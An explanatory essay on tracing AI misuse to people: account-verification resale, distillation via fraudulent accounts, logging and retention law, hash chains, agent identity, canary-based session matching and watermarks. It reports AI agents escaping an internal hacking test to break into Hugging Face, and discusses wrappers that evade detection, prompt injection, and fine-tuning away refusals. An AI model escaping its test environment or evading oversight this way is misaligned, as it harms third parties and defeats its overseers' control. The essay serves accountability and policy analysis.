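A borrowed identity can pass every step of a remote check, because the document is real and the face matches it. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) relays a report by the Telegram channel Baza about intermediaries who charge Russians 4,000 to 5,000 roubles to get a Claude account verified. They reportedly recruit citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, including construction workers, who show their own documents for a small fee. The report is thinly sourced, but the scheme it describes needs no technical skill.

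People often lend their accounts for innocent reasons. A couple may share a subscription, or a small firm may use its owner's login. A provider can look for sudden changes of device or location, but these also occur when people travel. It could ask for a new selfie before each dangerous request to confirm that the verified person is present, but this would annoy honest customers and do little to stop an agent from then working all night on somebody else's instructions.

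Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges, of which Anthropic attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

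Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought access through resellers that operated large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and the copying was mixed with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller replaced it. On average, each of the 24,000 accounts produced fewer than 700 exchanges, which would not look unusual for one busy programmer. Anthropic could see the pattern only when it compared accounts and found very similar requests arriving thousands of times.

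This account of competitors' behaviour comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping them. Anthropic says it named the three companies with high confidence, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Identity checks could make such networks more expensive. If each account needed a different living person, a reseller could no longer replace a banned account just by using another email address. But at the Russian price, 24,000 verified accounts would cost around 100 million roubles, or roughly a million dollars. An AI company could afford that to copy a leading model, though finding 24,000 willing people without attracting attention would be harder. A petty criminal who needs only one account could easily afford it.

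Checks on Claude subscribers would also have missed the traffic that the networks sent through Anthropic's developer platform and outside cloud companies. A reseller with one verified business account can serve thousands of unverified customers. To prevent this, a provider would have to make resellers check their own customers and then confirm that they had done so. Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most often.

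Anthropic identified the people behind the accounts by other means. It connected supposedly unrelated accounts through their payment methods, network addresses and the timing of their requests. Technical details attached to the requests led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot.

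## What providers must record, and who may read it

Anthropic could connect the resellers' accounts only because it had kept records of them. An AI company can keep far more than Anthropic needed to connect those accounts, including every word a customer typed, or it can delete nearly everything within a month.

### Four levels of record

Account and payment data show who signed up and who paid. Metadata includes details such as the time of each request, the network address and the amount of text, but not the content. A full request log adds the prompts and answers. Records of an agent's activity may also include its tool calls (the commands it uses to act on other systems) and what those systems sent back.

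Each level would answer a different question about the break-in at the clinic.

| Record | What it could establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment data | The reseller's name (from the provider), and the customer's account and card (from the reseller) | What the customer did |
| Metadata | That the reseller's account was busy at midnight, during the attack | Whether those requests concerned the clinic |
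| Prompts and answers | Whether the customer asked for a break-in or only for an earlier appointment | Whether the commands the model wrote ever ran |
| Tool calls | Which commands ran, in what order, and what the clinic's server returned | Who was at the keyboard |

The provider's record of tool calls relies partly on what the reseller reports. The model generates a command, but the reseller's software runs it and returns the result. A dishonest reseller could return a false result, so investigators would want to compare the provider's log with the clinic's.

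### Europe's logging duties

The EU AI Act requires logs only for "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review's examples include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI built into medical devices. The classification depends largely on what a system is meant for, so an agent rented out for general computer work, like the one that attacked the clinic, would probably not count as high-risk.

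In the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system in its work. If a bank uses purchased software to score loan applicants, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and major modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let deployers monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result.

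Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. Article 21 lets a competent authority obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request, but it gives no such right to a person harmed by the system.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring. The date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is now August 2, 2028. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A credit-scoring product launched in November 2027 and left largely unchanged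 might therefore never have to keep a log for the banks that use it.

The amendment also gave the EU's AI Office new powers over systems whose makers also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions. ChatGPT and Claude are examples of such systems. Officials can inspect a company's premises, copy its records and order it to retain data they need to check compliance with the Act. They may use what they collect only for the purposes of the Act, so police can't use these powers to find a hacker.

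### A log is not an explanation

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out that a person refused credit on the basis of a high-risk system's output has had a right to an explanation from the bank since August 2, 2026, but the duty to keep the logs that might support one starts sixteen months later. A bank might reply that the rules classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed too, so the right does not yet apply to any system.

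A log that complies with Article 12 may not explain why a particular loan was refused. Suppose a bank's AI agent retrieves an applicant's payment history, checks an address, asks a model to assess the risk and then rejects the loan. A log showing that every step ran would help the bank monitor the system, but it would not show whether an error in the payment history caused the refusal. The provider must also keep a description of how the system's components fit together for ten years under the Act, but that would not show what happened to one applicant.

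To find out which step mattered, an investigator can change one step and run the rest again. Mahale uses a small simulated chain to show how this can go wrong. A retrieval step produces *r*, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A later tool call produces *t*, which copies *r* nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is

*y* = ½*r* + ½*t*

Another step comes before the retrieval, but it has no effect. In the run under investigation, *r* and *t* were both 1, so *y* was 1.

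If the investigator repeats the useless first step and lets everything after it run afresh, the retrieval is random again and the average outcome falls to ½. Repeating the retrieval also gives an average of ½, so both steps seem to have made the same difference, although only the retrieval affected the outcome. The investigator can avoid this by reusing the random choices from the original run in all the later steps. Changing the useless step then makes no difference, while changing the retrieval still lowers the average to ½.

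This works only if the log recorded how each random choice was made, which the Act does not require. It also fails in about one run in ten. When the tool call reverses *r*, the two halves of the formula cancel and *y* is ½ regardless of what the retrieval produced, so a step that did affect the outcome appears to have had no effect.

Real models are harder to replay. Mahale cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times with its randomness setting at zero and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the server's workload affected the calculations. Mahale's proposed record would therefore include software versions and any outside data the agent had read, as well as the order and content of its steps. No company has tried to keep such a record, and parts of it would be expensive.

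*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* instead criticizes ordinary logs for leaving out what people did. In the loan case, it matters whether an employee reviewed the refusal and had the authority to reverse it. A draft European standard on logging may fill some of these gaps. The gaps matter less for the clinic, which mainly needs to know which commands ran and who asked for them.

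### How long companies keep requests

Outside the high-risk categories, retention depends mostly on company policy. The retention periods below come from OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) and from company documents dated May 2026 that Ansari examined in *Beyond Training* (2026).

| Service | Usual retention | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Legal or security reasons |
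| OpenAI's developer platform | 30 days for abuse-monitoring logs | Customers with a zero-retention agreement, whose prompts and answers OpenAI never logs |
| Google's Vertex AI, standard tier | 90 days for abuse monitoring | Certain models, in the row below |
| Google's Vertex AI, certain models with dangerous uses, including Claude Mythos and Fable | 60 days for abuse monitoring | |

Suppose investigators take 45 days to get from the clinic's server log to the provider. OpenAI would have deleted its default log two weeks earlier, while either of Google's logs would still exist. If the reseller had a zero-retention agreement, there would have been no transcript to find. A bank that built a high-risk system on OpenAI's platform would need its own log to meet a six-month retention duty, because OpenAI's lasts only 30 days.

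Ansari rates how ready twenty methods of governing AI use are, on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". He or she relies on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon's cloud business, and chooses the more cautious rating when sources disagree. A second person rated seven of the methods, giving five the same rating and the other two a rating one step more cautious.

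Fifteen of the twenty methods received the top rating, including authenticated accounts with traceable requests, which all four companies offer. The rating means only that the basic technology is in commercial use. Ansari notes that authenticating an account is not a full know-your-customer check. Much of the evidence concerns tools that business customers use to audit their own accounts, so it does not show that a regulator could get the records.

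Ansari then considered twelve kinds of adversary, one for each combination of three levels of capability and four roles, such as user or deployer. Account tracing was adequate against two, partly effective against two and inadequate against two, and did not apply to the other six. None of the twenty methods was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, so logging works best when the company keeping the log is honest.

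### Detecting a falsified log

A reseller that expects the clinic to sue might delete a few incriminating lines from its log. A hash chain can expose this. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and changing the text almost certainly changes the code. In a hash chain, the code for each entry covers both the entry and the previous code:

*new hash* = H(*entry*, *previous hash*)

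In a toy version simple enough to work out by hand, each entry has a number. Its hash comes from multiplying the previous hash by 3, adding the entry's number, and keeping the last two digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Event | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent starts work | 12 | 3 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Agent enters the clinic's server | 45 | 3 × 12 + 45 = 81 | 81 |
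| 3 | Agent copies the patient list | 30 | 3 × 81 + 30 = 273 | 73 |
| 4 | Agent deletes appointments | 8 | 3 × 73 + 8 = 227 | 27 |

Suppose the reseller deletes entry 3. An auditor checking the log goes straight from entry 2 to entry 4 and calculates 3 × 81 + 8 = 251, which gives a hash of 51. The log lists 27, so something is missing or altered. In this toy version, a forger could easily invent an entry that restores the right number, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with the functions real systems use, such as SHA-256.

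The reseller can still delete entry 3 and recalculate every later hash, replacing 27 with 51. It can also delete entry 4, leaving a valid three-entry chain that ends in 73. An auditor who sees only the reseller's log would notice neither change. If the reseller had already sent the final hash, 27, to someone outside the company, that person could detect either change. The outsider needs only the hash, not the customers' words. The reseller must send hashes often, however, because it can rewrite anything it has logged since the last one it sent.

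A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If a reseller turns logging off before an attack on a clinic and on again afterwards, the entries on either side of the gap still link correctly. The clinic's own log may reveal the omission by showing commands that arrived at times when the reseller's log has no entries.

Hashes can also make deletion easier. Mahale would let a company put only the hash of each input and output in its record, provided the text remains available for the retention period. The company could then delete the text on schedule without breaking the chain.

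### When a court stops deletion

A court can order a company to keep data it has promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over copyright, and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence of how it used their journalism. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything. She asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

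The publishers asked again, and OpenAI still did not say whether it would preserve those chats voluntarily. On May 13, Wang's order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) required the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for their deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI argued in its objection, filed in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and that no evidence justified its breadth. Wang replied that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. He reasoned that some users might delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to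 infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025).

The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most developers, but not Enterprise or Edu customers or developers with zero-retention agreements. Privacy therefore depended on the contract, and ordinary subscribers had less of it. OpenAI stored the data separately and said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it.

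OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs ended on September 26, 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs for accounts linked to a list of websites, many of them apparently news sites. This narrower duty shows that the parties could eventually agree on whose records mattered, though the publishers may have needed months of litigation to draw up the list.

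An order to preserve records does not let the other side read them. The publishers wanted 120 million conversations and OpenAI offered 20 million. The Decoder reports that OpenAI estimated it would take about 12 weeks to prepare the smaller sample and about 36 to prepare the larger one. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI negotiated the sample down to 20 million.

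In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused the company of deleting conversation logs and spending two years concealing tools for searching them. Сизов adds that, according to the publishers, OpenAI already had a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations when they sued. If these allegations are true, OpenAI could have searched its records much more easily than it had claimed.

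The publishers wanted to know what ChatGPT had written, not who had used it. The clinic could ask a court for a similar order limited to one account on one night, but it would have to act before the provider's normal deletion date.

In the United States, police can generally get an account holder's name and payment details with a subpoena, but need a judge's warrant for the contents of stored messages. They can also require a company to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek a subpoena or warrant. Congress wrote these rules in 1986 for phone and computer services, and how they apply to chatbots is less certain.

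### How much to keep

Keeping records longer helps investigations that move slowly, but each extra month exposes more innocent users if hackers break in or a government misuses its powers. Suppose a provider receives a billion requests a day, and that half of all investigations reach it within 30 days, 80% within 90 days and 90% within 180 days.

| Retention | Requests on file | Investigations that arrive in time |
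|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 billion | 50% |
| 90 days | 90 billion | 80% |
| 180 days | 180 billion | 90% |

Extending retention from 30 to 90 days adds 60 billion stored requests and helps 30 more investigations in every hundred. Extending it again to 180 days adds another 90 billion requests and helps only ten more. The investigation figures are invented, so a legislature choosing a retention period should ask providers how old records usually are when investigators request them. OpenAI warned the court that keeping deleted chats longer would increase the risk of a breach. It had an interest in saying so, but a breach would expose more chats if more were stored.

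Providers could store less about innocent users in several ways. A provider could keep metadata for six months but the text for only 30 days. After 30 days, investigators could still identify the reseller's account, but could no longer see what the customer had asked for. A provider could instead keep text longer only when its safeguards flag a request. That would probably preserve the record of an obvious attack on the clinic, but could miss a better disguised one.

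Customers can also store the text themselves. For some models, Google can write the requests and answers to a database that the customer owns. This suits a hospital that wants to audit its staff, but is no use if the customer is the attacker. The provider could keep hashes of the text, which would let a reseller prove that its transcript was genuine but would not force a dishonest reseller to produce it.

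The best compromise is probably to keep text for a short period, keep flagged requests longer, and let investigators freeze a particular account's records quickly. Freezing is difficult when several companies stand between the victim and the provider, because on the first day the clinic knows only a network address. The cloud company could freeze its records and identify the reseller to the police, who could then ask the reseller to freeze its records and identify the provider. The Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, already provides for this with internet traffic data. Nobody would have to hand over a customer's prompts until a court had considered the request.

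## Tracing an agent's action or an AI-made text to a person

Investigators can freeze records only if they know who holds them. After an attack by an AI agent, the victim can often see what the agent did but not which provider's model it used, let alone which account. The provider has the account and perhaps a transcript, but may not know that anyone was harmed. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this the attribution gap. Investigators face the same gap with human attackers, and can close it for a single incident by combining platform records, server logs, payments and court orders. Chocron and colleagues worry that agents will cause incidents faster than anyone can investigate them one at a time.

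### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It still could not identify the model that powered the agents, or even determine whether that model was hosted or open-weight.

The agents were OpenAI's and had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) says its security team had noticed the unusual activity. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that on July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that had turned up in OpenAI's investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because of the attack, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

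Identity checks on customers would not have helped, because no customer was involved. OpenAI found that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, and had relayed traffic through one of them. An investigator who followed the network traffic could have traced the attack to that account's owner, who had nothing to do with it.

### Identifiers that others can see

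Hugging Face could have used an agent identifier to find out whom to call. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues propose attaching one to each "instance", meaning one running copy of an agent with its own user, history and tools. The identifier could link to other facts about the instance, such as which tools it may use. Two copies of the same agent need separate identifiers because they may have different users and behave differently.

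Anyone can copy a plain label, so a reliable identifier needs a digital signature. The company running the agent creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes. The agent's software signs each request with the private key, and a website checks the signature with the public one. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests this way. A website can use the signature to confirm that a request came from OpenAI's agent, but not to identify the customer using it.

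Visible identifiers are most useful when the user is careless. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a badly configured agent that checks prices millions of times an hour and slows down the service it queries. If the agent had an identifier, the service could report it and the provider could stop it, without either needing the user's name.

Attackers can leave the identifier off. Websites could refuse agents without one, but they would first have to recognise that a visitor was an agent. The agent that attacked the clinic broke into the server, so a rule about which agents the booking site accepted would not have stopped it.

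### Identity binding that stays private

Identity binding means checking a person's or company's legal identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. Chan and colleagues compare this to car registration, where a registry links a number plate to a driver. Access to the link could be limited to authorised parties, or an outsider might learn only that some real person is responsible for the agent.

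Arbel and colleagues compare private binding to paying by card. The shop learns that the card is valid, while the bank knows whose it is and reveals the name only under legal process.

An agent may need to be linked to more than one party. If an employee runs an agent for a company, the employee, the manager who reviews its work and the company could all bear some responsibility. An insurer might also have agreed to cover any damage. An ordinary login identifies only the user, and often only by a pseudonym.

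Software could attach a record linking an agent to a person to everything the agent sends, but a user could remove it, and anyone who read it might learn the user's identity. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the record instead. The intermediary would then be a target for hackers. One Chinese system reduces that risk by splitting the information needed to identify a user between separate bodies.

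With private binding, the clinic could have sent the agent's identifier to the intermediary instead of following the trail from the cloud company to the reseller and the payment company, but only if the attacker had left the identifier on.

### Matching the victim's evidence to a session

Chocron and colleagues propose a method that does not need the attacker's cooperation. An agent that uses a hosted model has to send the provider much of what it reads. If the agent reads a distinctive phrase, the same phrase should appear in the provider's log, next to an account. Chocron and colleagues call such a phrase a "canary". Their protocol has four steps:

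1. The victim reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The authority puts canaries in something the agent will read. If the agent answers messages or calls, the authority can contact it directly. Otherwise it has to guess where the agent will go next and leave marked files or pages there, with an alarm that records when the agent opens them.
2. The authority sends the canaries to each participating provider, with a narrow time window around the moment when the agent read them.
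3. The provider searches the model inputs of every session active in that window.
4. If it finds a match, the provider can warn or suspend the account, or pass the result to the authority for investigation.

The provider does not show the authority any unrelated conversations, and ordinary users do not have to register their agents.

The simplest canary is an invented reference code. Any long enough text works if it is unique in the time window, so a victim may not need to plant anything. If the clinic's agent had sent the model an unusual file name from the server, the clinic could have asked an authority to have providers search for that name around midnight. The search would have led to the reseller's account, but the reseller would still have had to identify its customer.

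Hugging Face's files could have served the same purpose. OpenAI would have found a match only if it had searched the logs of its own experiments as well as its customers' requests. A provider can't search a customer's prompts if it doesn't store them.

Malicious users may try to hide the canaries. Chocron and colleagues assume that such a user can run a "wrapper", a program that deletes, translates or rewords whatever the agent reads before the provider receives it. The user may know everything about the protocol except which canaries the authority chose. They also assume that the provider is honest and does not warn the user. The protocol does not cover models that users run on their own hardware.

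Malicious users can destroy a reference code by rewording the content, so the authority marks the content's meaning or style instead. In a phone call, one such "semantic canary" might be that the caller sounds angry. Many other callers sound angry too, so the authority picks several properties at random from a long list, and the provider looks for sessions that contain most of them.

The properties should be ordinary, about equally common and relevant to the agent's task. Because they are relevant, a wrapper that removes them also removes information the agent needs. For instance, a scam agent that cannot tell when its victim is getting angry will probably be worse at scamming.

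### How well the matching worked

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on 200,000 computer-generated conversations, on web pages from a public archive, and on an agent given fifteen hacking puzzles. When users did not try to hide anything, exact codes worked almost perfectly. The search recovered every code planted in the conversations and in the puzzle servers' replies. Codes on web pages sometimes disappeared when software reduced a page to its main text, so their survival depended on where the authority put them.

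Semantic canaries were less reliable. In the tests below, the authority planted five properties each time.

| | Web pages | Conversations | Hacking puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties needed for a match | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Marked items found, no evasion | 96.9% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Found after general rewording | 96.2% | 83.1% | 92.9% |
| Found after targeted rewriting | 93.9% | 19.2% | 71.4% |
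| Unmarked items wrongly matched | 10.6% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

Detection failed most often in conversations, where a user who knew the full list of possible properties and rewrote each one escaped detection about four times in five. Planting nine properties instead of five raised detection after such rewriting to 84.7%. The rewriting doubled the length of the messages and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers.

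Evasion also made the hacking agent less effective. In runs with six planted properties, targeted rewriting cut the share of puzzles the agent solved from 39% to 17%. But the agent and its wrapper both used a small model, and a stronger model might reword the content with less effect on the agent's performance.

A user could also discard anything that contained too many properties on the list. To be certain of avoiding a match in these tests, the user would have had to discard 84% of ordinary conversations, 46% of web pages or 43% of puzzle sessions. Discarding that much would ruin a mass scam, but a patient spy with one target might accept it.

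False matches are a bigger problem for innocent users. If 100,000 conversations are active in the time window, a 1.5% false-match rate would produce about 1,500 false matches. A stricter setting in the paper cuts the rate to 0.2%, or about 200 false matches, but misses 21% of marked conversations. An abuse team could review that many accounts, but the provider should not give the police all those users' names.

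Repeating the test on the same accounts would reduce false matches. If the two tests were independent, only four innocent accounts in a million would match twice, while the right account would do so 62% of the time. In practice, the real error rate would be higher, because an innocent customer whose calls often happen to contain the chosen properties could match twice.

The results may also overstate how well the method works. The marked web pages and puzzle sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more material to match. The false-match rate for hacking puzzles is based on only 150 sessions, and nobody tested the protocol on a real provider's traffic.

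A government could misuse the protocol by planting a canary on a banned news site and asking providers which users' agents had read it. Chocron and colleagues would allow only authorised requests and keep records of them, but that is little protection if the government misusing the protocol also authorises the requests.

### Where a chain of delegation breaks

Even when a provider finds the right session, the agent in it may have been working for another agent. Suppose a person asks an assistant to arrange a trip, and the assistant hands the hotel booking to a second agent, which uses a third to make the payment. An investigator has to trace this chain of delegation from the payment back to the person.

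In a well-designed system, each agent receives a signed token, a digital permission that states what it may do and for how long. Arbel and colleagues describe an assistant that lets one copy of itself inspect network settings without changing them and another spend up to $100. A bank can check the signature and spending limit on the second copy's token before it pays. After an incident, investigators can trace the token back to whoever issued it.

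The chain can break in several places:

- The person may give the agent a password instead of a token, so the records cannot show whether the person or the agent acted.
- An agent may pass on its own token instead of issuing a new one, so that its helper's actions look like its own.
- A service may handle the next step through its own account, in which case outsiders see only the service. The clinic's reseller created this kind of break.
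- An attacker may steal a valid credential, and the chain then leads to its owner.
- A web page may contain hidden instructions that redirect the agent, an attack called prompt injection. Every token is still valid, but the chain leads to the user and not to whoever wrote the instructions.

Agents can also disappear before anyone investigates. In Arbel and colleagues' story about the householder's internet connection, the small agents that probed neighbouring networks had shut down months before the FBI arrived, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection. Signed records of who granted permission could outlast the agents if someone kept them.

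### Registering agents under a legal entity

Arbel and colleagues want every chain of attribution to end at a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which would be owned by humans and run by AI agents. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued.

When someone founded an A-corp, one agent would receive a master key and could issue limited tokens to other agents. A national registry would record the company's owners and public keys. A business could then check in a fraction of a second that an agent was acting for a registered A-corp and within its limits, such as a $10,000 cap on commitments. The law would treat anything an agent did with a valid token as the company's act, so the company could not escape liability by blaming a subordinate agent.

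This would provide what Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity, a link from an agent's action to a human. They also want "thick" identity, a way to tell which collection of software counts as one agent with stable goals, so that penalties can change its behaviour.

They expect thick identity to emerge through competition. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. If an A-corp's managers share the master key with agents that have different goals, those agents may spend its money or get it sued. They therefore expect the A-corps that survive to act consistently and try to avoid penalties.

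Arbel and colleagues offer no experiment to support this prediction, and the Hugging Face intrusion is a reason to doubt it. The agents were trying to solve a test with computing power that OpenAI had supplied, so the threat of a fine on a company might not have influenced them.

Arbel and colleagues do not think voluntary registration would be enough. It wouldn't help a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, who had no chance to check the car's registration, and a seller of illegal goods would prefer not to check. Arbel and colleagues would eventually make registration compulsory for agents that take significant public actions, and require businesses to verify it. A milder version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

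They answer three objections:

- To the charge that they treat software as if it had feelings, they reply that agents only have to behave as if they pursue goals.
- An agent might behave well until it was rich enough to turn on people. They reply that the law could see an A-corp's assets and confiscate them. This assumes that the state would still be stronger than the agent, which is what the objection questions.
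- A-corps might take over much of the economy. They reply that governments could tax them and redistribute the money, and that humans would keep the vote.

Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, which is a more immediate concern for victims. The clinic might win its case against an A-corp that has only $500 in its account. Courts could make the owners pay if they had given the company too little money or used it for fraud, but that would take more litigation. Compulsory insurance would be simpler.

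The proposal is unclear about privacy. Arbel and colleagues say that an agent's credential need not reveal its owner in ordinary transactions, but also that A-corps "publicly tie AI actions to known humans". If anyone can look up an A-corp's owner in the registry, withholding the owner's name from a shop does little to protect their privacy. The registry also would not list a criminal who runs an unregistered agent.

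### Official standards for agent identity

Official standards are at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how organisations should identify agents, limit their authority and record their actions. NIST asked for comments on a possible project based on existing standards such as OAuth, which lets one program act for a user within set limits without knowing the user's password. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on signed requests from automated visitors to websites.

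This work is likely to help companies manage their own agents first, because a company already knows its employees. A shared way of signing requests would also let a website identify the company behind an agent. Neither would give a stranger the name of the person using the agent; disclosing that name would require a law or a contract.

### Labels that show AI made something

Text, pictures and recordings made with AI can carry marks that show an AI system made them or that identify the user. The first kind can help a voter judge whether a suspicious video is real, while the second can help someone the video defames find out whom to sue. Labelling laws in the EU, China and California mostly serve the first purpose.

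The EU AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, sound and video, but the marks do not have to identify the user. Organisations must disclose when they publish deepfakes or AI-written text on matters of public interest, though the text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties took effect in August 2026, but providers had until December to start marking the output of systems already on sale.

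China has required both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. The hidden label includes the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Users can ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. Because Chinese providers must verify their users' identities, the record can be used to identify the person who received the content.

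California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers with more than a million monthly users, and covers images, video and sound but not text. Providers must put a hidden mark in the content that includes their name, the system, the date and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free detection tool, which must not reveal personal information found in the content. The state postponed the law's start to August 2, 2026. A provider could use the identifier to find the account that generated the content if it kept a record linking the two, but the law does not require such a record.

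### Testing a text for a watermark

Plain text has no place for a hidden label, so a text watermark is built into the choice of words. Before the model writes each word, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from the first. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count how many words came from the first list.

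Suppose that list would supply half the words of an unmarked text. In a text of 200 words, a detector would expect 100 from the list, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.1. If it finds 130, the text is

*z* = (130 − 100) / 7.1 ≈ 4.2

standard deviations above the average. Only about one unmarked text in 100,000 would score that high by chance, so this is strong evidence that the text came from the watermarked model.

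It is much weaker evidence about who used the model. If a provider gave each of its 100 million users a separate key and tested the text against all of them, about 1,000 innocent users would match at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000.

If the text were 450 words long and 65% of the words still came from the list, *z* would be about 6.4, which corresponds to roughly one false alarm in ten billion. The provider would then have about a 1% chance of any false match among its 100 million users. Investigators who had already narrowed the search to 50 accounts could rely on the 200-word text, because the chance of any false match among those accounts would be about one in 2,000.

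A watermark would be little use in tracing the agent that broke into the clinic. About one in a thousand unmarked ten-word commands would consist entirely of words from the list by chance, so even a full match would be weak evidence of a watermark. Commands also leave the model little choice of words.

Rewording removes many watermarks. Chocron and colleagues note that passing a text through a second model can destroy the watermark while keeping the meaning. A provider that stores its outputs can instead search them for similar text. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna and colleagues searched a database of 15 million AI-generated texts and detected 80% to 97% of reworded ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written texts. If the provider also stores the account behind each output, a correct match shows who generated the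 text, though someone else may have published it.

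## Open-weight models and rented computing power

A provider that searches its stored outputs can find only text that its own computers produced. Account checks and request logs do not cover an open-weight model that someone runs at home, and only the cloud company can identify a customer who runs one on rented hardware. Governments that want to control AI use beyond hosted models have therefore turned to the companies that sell chips and rent out computing power.

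### Why safeguards do not survive a download

When a provider hosts a model, the login page, the request log and the classifiers that block dangerous requests all run on the provider's computers. Someone who downloads the model's weights, a very large file of numbers, can run the model without any of that software. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so if Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, anyone could have had something close to Mythos 5 by leaving out the classifiers.

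Developers build other safeguards into the weights by training models to refuse certain requests. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which can undo the refusals for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. That is harder to reverse, though a user can still give the model the missing documents to read.

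Developers often publish weights under a licence that forbids misuse. To enforce it, the developer first has to find out who broke it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The *International AI Safety Report* puts the gap at "less than a year". In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the gap averaged about three months. Epoch combined each model's results on many standard tests into one score, then measured how long open-weight models took to match the best closed ones. In August 2025, it had estimated that a model small enough to run on one gaming graphics card could match the leading models from six to twelve months earlier.

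These estimates are more than a year old, and test scores may overstate what open-weight models can do, since a developer can tune a model for well-known tests. More recently, Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests of one narrow task. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, has published the weights of earlier models in the series. But the flaws were fairly easy to find, so the result is weak evidence of how Kimi would perform in the difficult attacks that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos.

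Suppose that in January a closed model becomes the first that can break into a hospital's network unaided, and its provider checks the passport of everyone who asks for that kind of help. If open-weight models are six months behind, the attackers the provider turned away can download an equally good tool in July. Checks on the provider's next model will also delay attackers by about six months, so identity checks can restrict access to the newest capabilities only temporarily.

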